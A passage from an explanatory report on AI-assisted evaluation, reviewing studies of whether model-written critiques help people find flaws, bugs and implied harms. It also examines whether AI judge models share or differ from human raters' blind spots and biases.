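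An AI judge might do better than Perspective, which isn't a general language model and can't weigh context in a prompt. Chance and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators came from professional networks in AI and don't represent their communities. The annotators' disagreement is still a problem for AI feedback, because it means a judge has no single community verdict to reproduce. If a user asks a chatbot to polish a post containing a reclaimed slur, the best answer may depend on who the user is, which the judge usually can't find out.

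### Do critiques help people find flaws?

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to find flaws in summaries, with and without critiques written by a model. Some summaries contained a misleading flaw that their writers had deliberately planted and recorded. People working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and people who also saw eight of the model's critiques found it 45% of the time. The share of their criticisms that were valid hardly changed (73% without help and 71% with it). The critiques also lowered the average score for summaries written by a model from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

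Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested how well a model called CriticGPT finds bugs in code. Contractors planted bugs in ChatGPT's answers, and CriticGPT caught many more of them than other contractors did, although they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who used its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone.

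McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. Where the critic reported a problem, people who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had picked out, and a critique may persuade people as well as inform them. Still, the result suggests that critiques can reveal problems that raters missed in general answers.

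More recent results are less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people knew that a model was usually but not always right. The forms of help it tested gave no overall advantage, although in one study, seeing arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong. In the other, people became more confident in the model's answers after doing their own research online, even when those answers were wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that raters given a persuasive explanation may always defer to it.

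Good presentation can also mislead newer critic models. *Tampered ML* (October 2026) tested frontier models on pairs of research proposals that differed by a single planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the two proposals affected their choices. They also favored detail and conventional methods, even when those features contained the flaw. Similarly, Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the most assertive answers.

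### Critiques of implied harm

A bug or a misleading summary is fairly easy to check once someone has pointed it out. So is the café feedback, because a rater who reads "the budget has no line for rent" can look at the budget. A claim that the newsletter paragraph insinuates something about the new families is harder to check.

*LLM-C3MOD* (2025) comes closest to testing help with implied harm. Three people who weren't Korean judged whether 12 Korean comments were offensive, then judged them again with a language model's notes on the cultural background. Their average score rose from 0.22 to 0.61, which corresponds to going from 8 to 22 correct judgments out of 36. Guessing would have given about 18, so the comments must have been misleading to outsiders. The researchers chose the comments by hand, and people may do better on a second try, so the real benefit could be much smaller.

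GPT-4o improved from 0.67 to 0.92 on the same task. Both scores were higher than the corresponding human ones, so the developer would have done better here to use the model's judgments. People can add more when they have information the model lacks. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a fact-checking study, found that human raters were significantly more accurate than the AI on examples where the AI was less confident. Sending low-confidence cases to people makes sense for fact-checking, but it could miss coded phrases, because a model that interprets one literally may still have high confidence.

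None of these experiments gave raters critiques pointing out insinuations, flattery or hidden advertising in pairs of outputs. A proper test would have to include harmless pairs, because a model that has to name a problem will name one even when there is none. Saunders and colleagues' model, for example, had to write a critique even when the answer was perfect. Given the results in *Confirmation bias*, it would be worth showing raters the best innocent reading of a passage next to the suspicious one.

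### Do models inherit raters' blind spots?

Developers train many judge models partly on human labels, so a judge might miss whatever the raters missed. *ToxiFrench* (2025) gives an example of a post that both could misread. In some French online communities, "Suédois" (Swedes) is a sarcastic code for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. GPT-4o-mini read a post containing the word as a price comparison, and the researchers think a human annotator who didn't know the code would probably have made the same mistake. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) also found that model moderators had trouble with implicit racial and gender bias.

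But a shared mistake doesn't show that the model learned it from raters. A model may miss a code because its pretraining text contained few examples of it. De Kock and colleagues note that developers often remove toxic text before pretraining, which makes models less likely to produce such text but may make them worse at understanding it.

Other evidence suggests that models don't simply inherit raters' blind spots. GPT-4 detected many more dog whistles than the crowdworkers did, and much of its knowledge presumably came from pretraining. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that pretraining often gives models a broader picture of common groups than a single annotator has. For example, an older annotator who has to guess how Generation Z would judge the slang word "slay" may think mainly of the young people they know. The models' advantage probably shrinks for small groups whose coded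 language rarely appears in public text.

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic on data from the same pool of people it later helped, and it still led them to flaws they would otherwise have missed. People don't all miss the same things, so a model can learn from the times somebody noticed a kind of flaw and then look for it every time. It couldn't learn to spot a code this way if nobody in the pool had ever recognised it.

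Models also have biases that people don't share. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers and chose the one with more visible formatting, such as headings and bullet points, 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. Two people are a very small sample, but the largest gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

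A single judge also makes the same mistake in every comparison. In the earlier savings example, the fair answer gets the higher reward if more than 18% of raters notice the slant in the other answer. Suppose 25% of a human pool notices it, and the developer replaces the pool with a model that misses this slant and favors the same writing style as the other 75%. The slanted answer will then get the higher reward, even if the model detects more harms than people do on average. This is a good reason to keep some human labels and to examine cases where an informed person and the model disagree.

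McAleese and colleagues trained a model to critique code by having contractors plant bugs and describe each one, so the training data didn't depend on anyone noticing the bugs later. People who know coded language or sales tactics could do the same with ordinary text, adding an insinuation to a harmless newsletter paragraph and explaining how it works. A critic model could then learn from harms that most raters would have missed, though only from those that someone knew how to plant.
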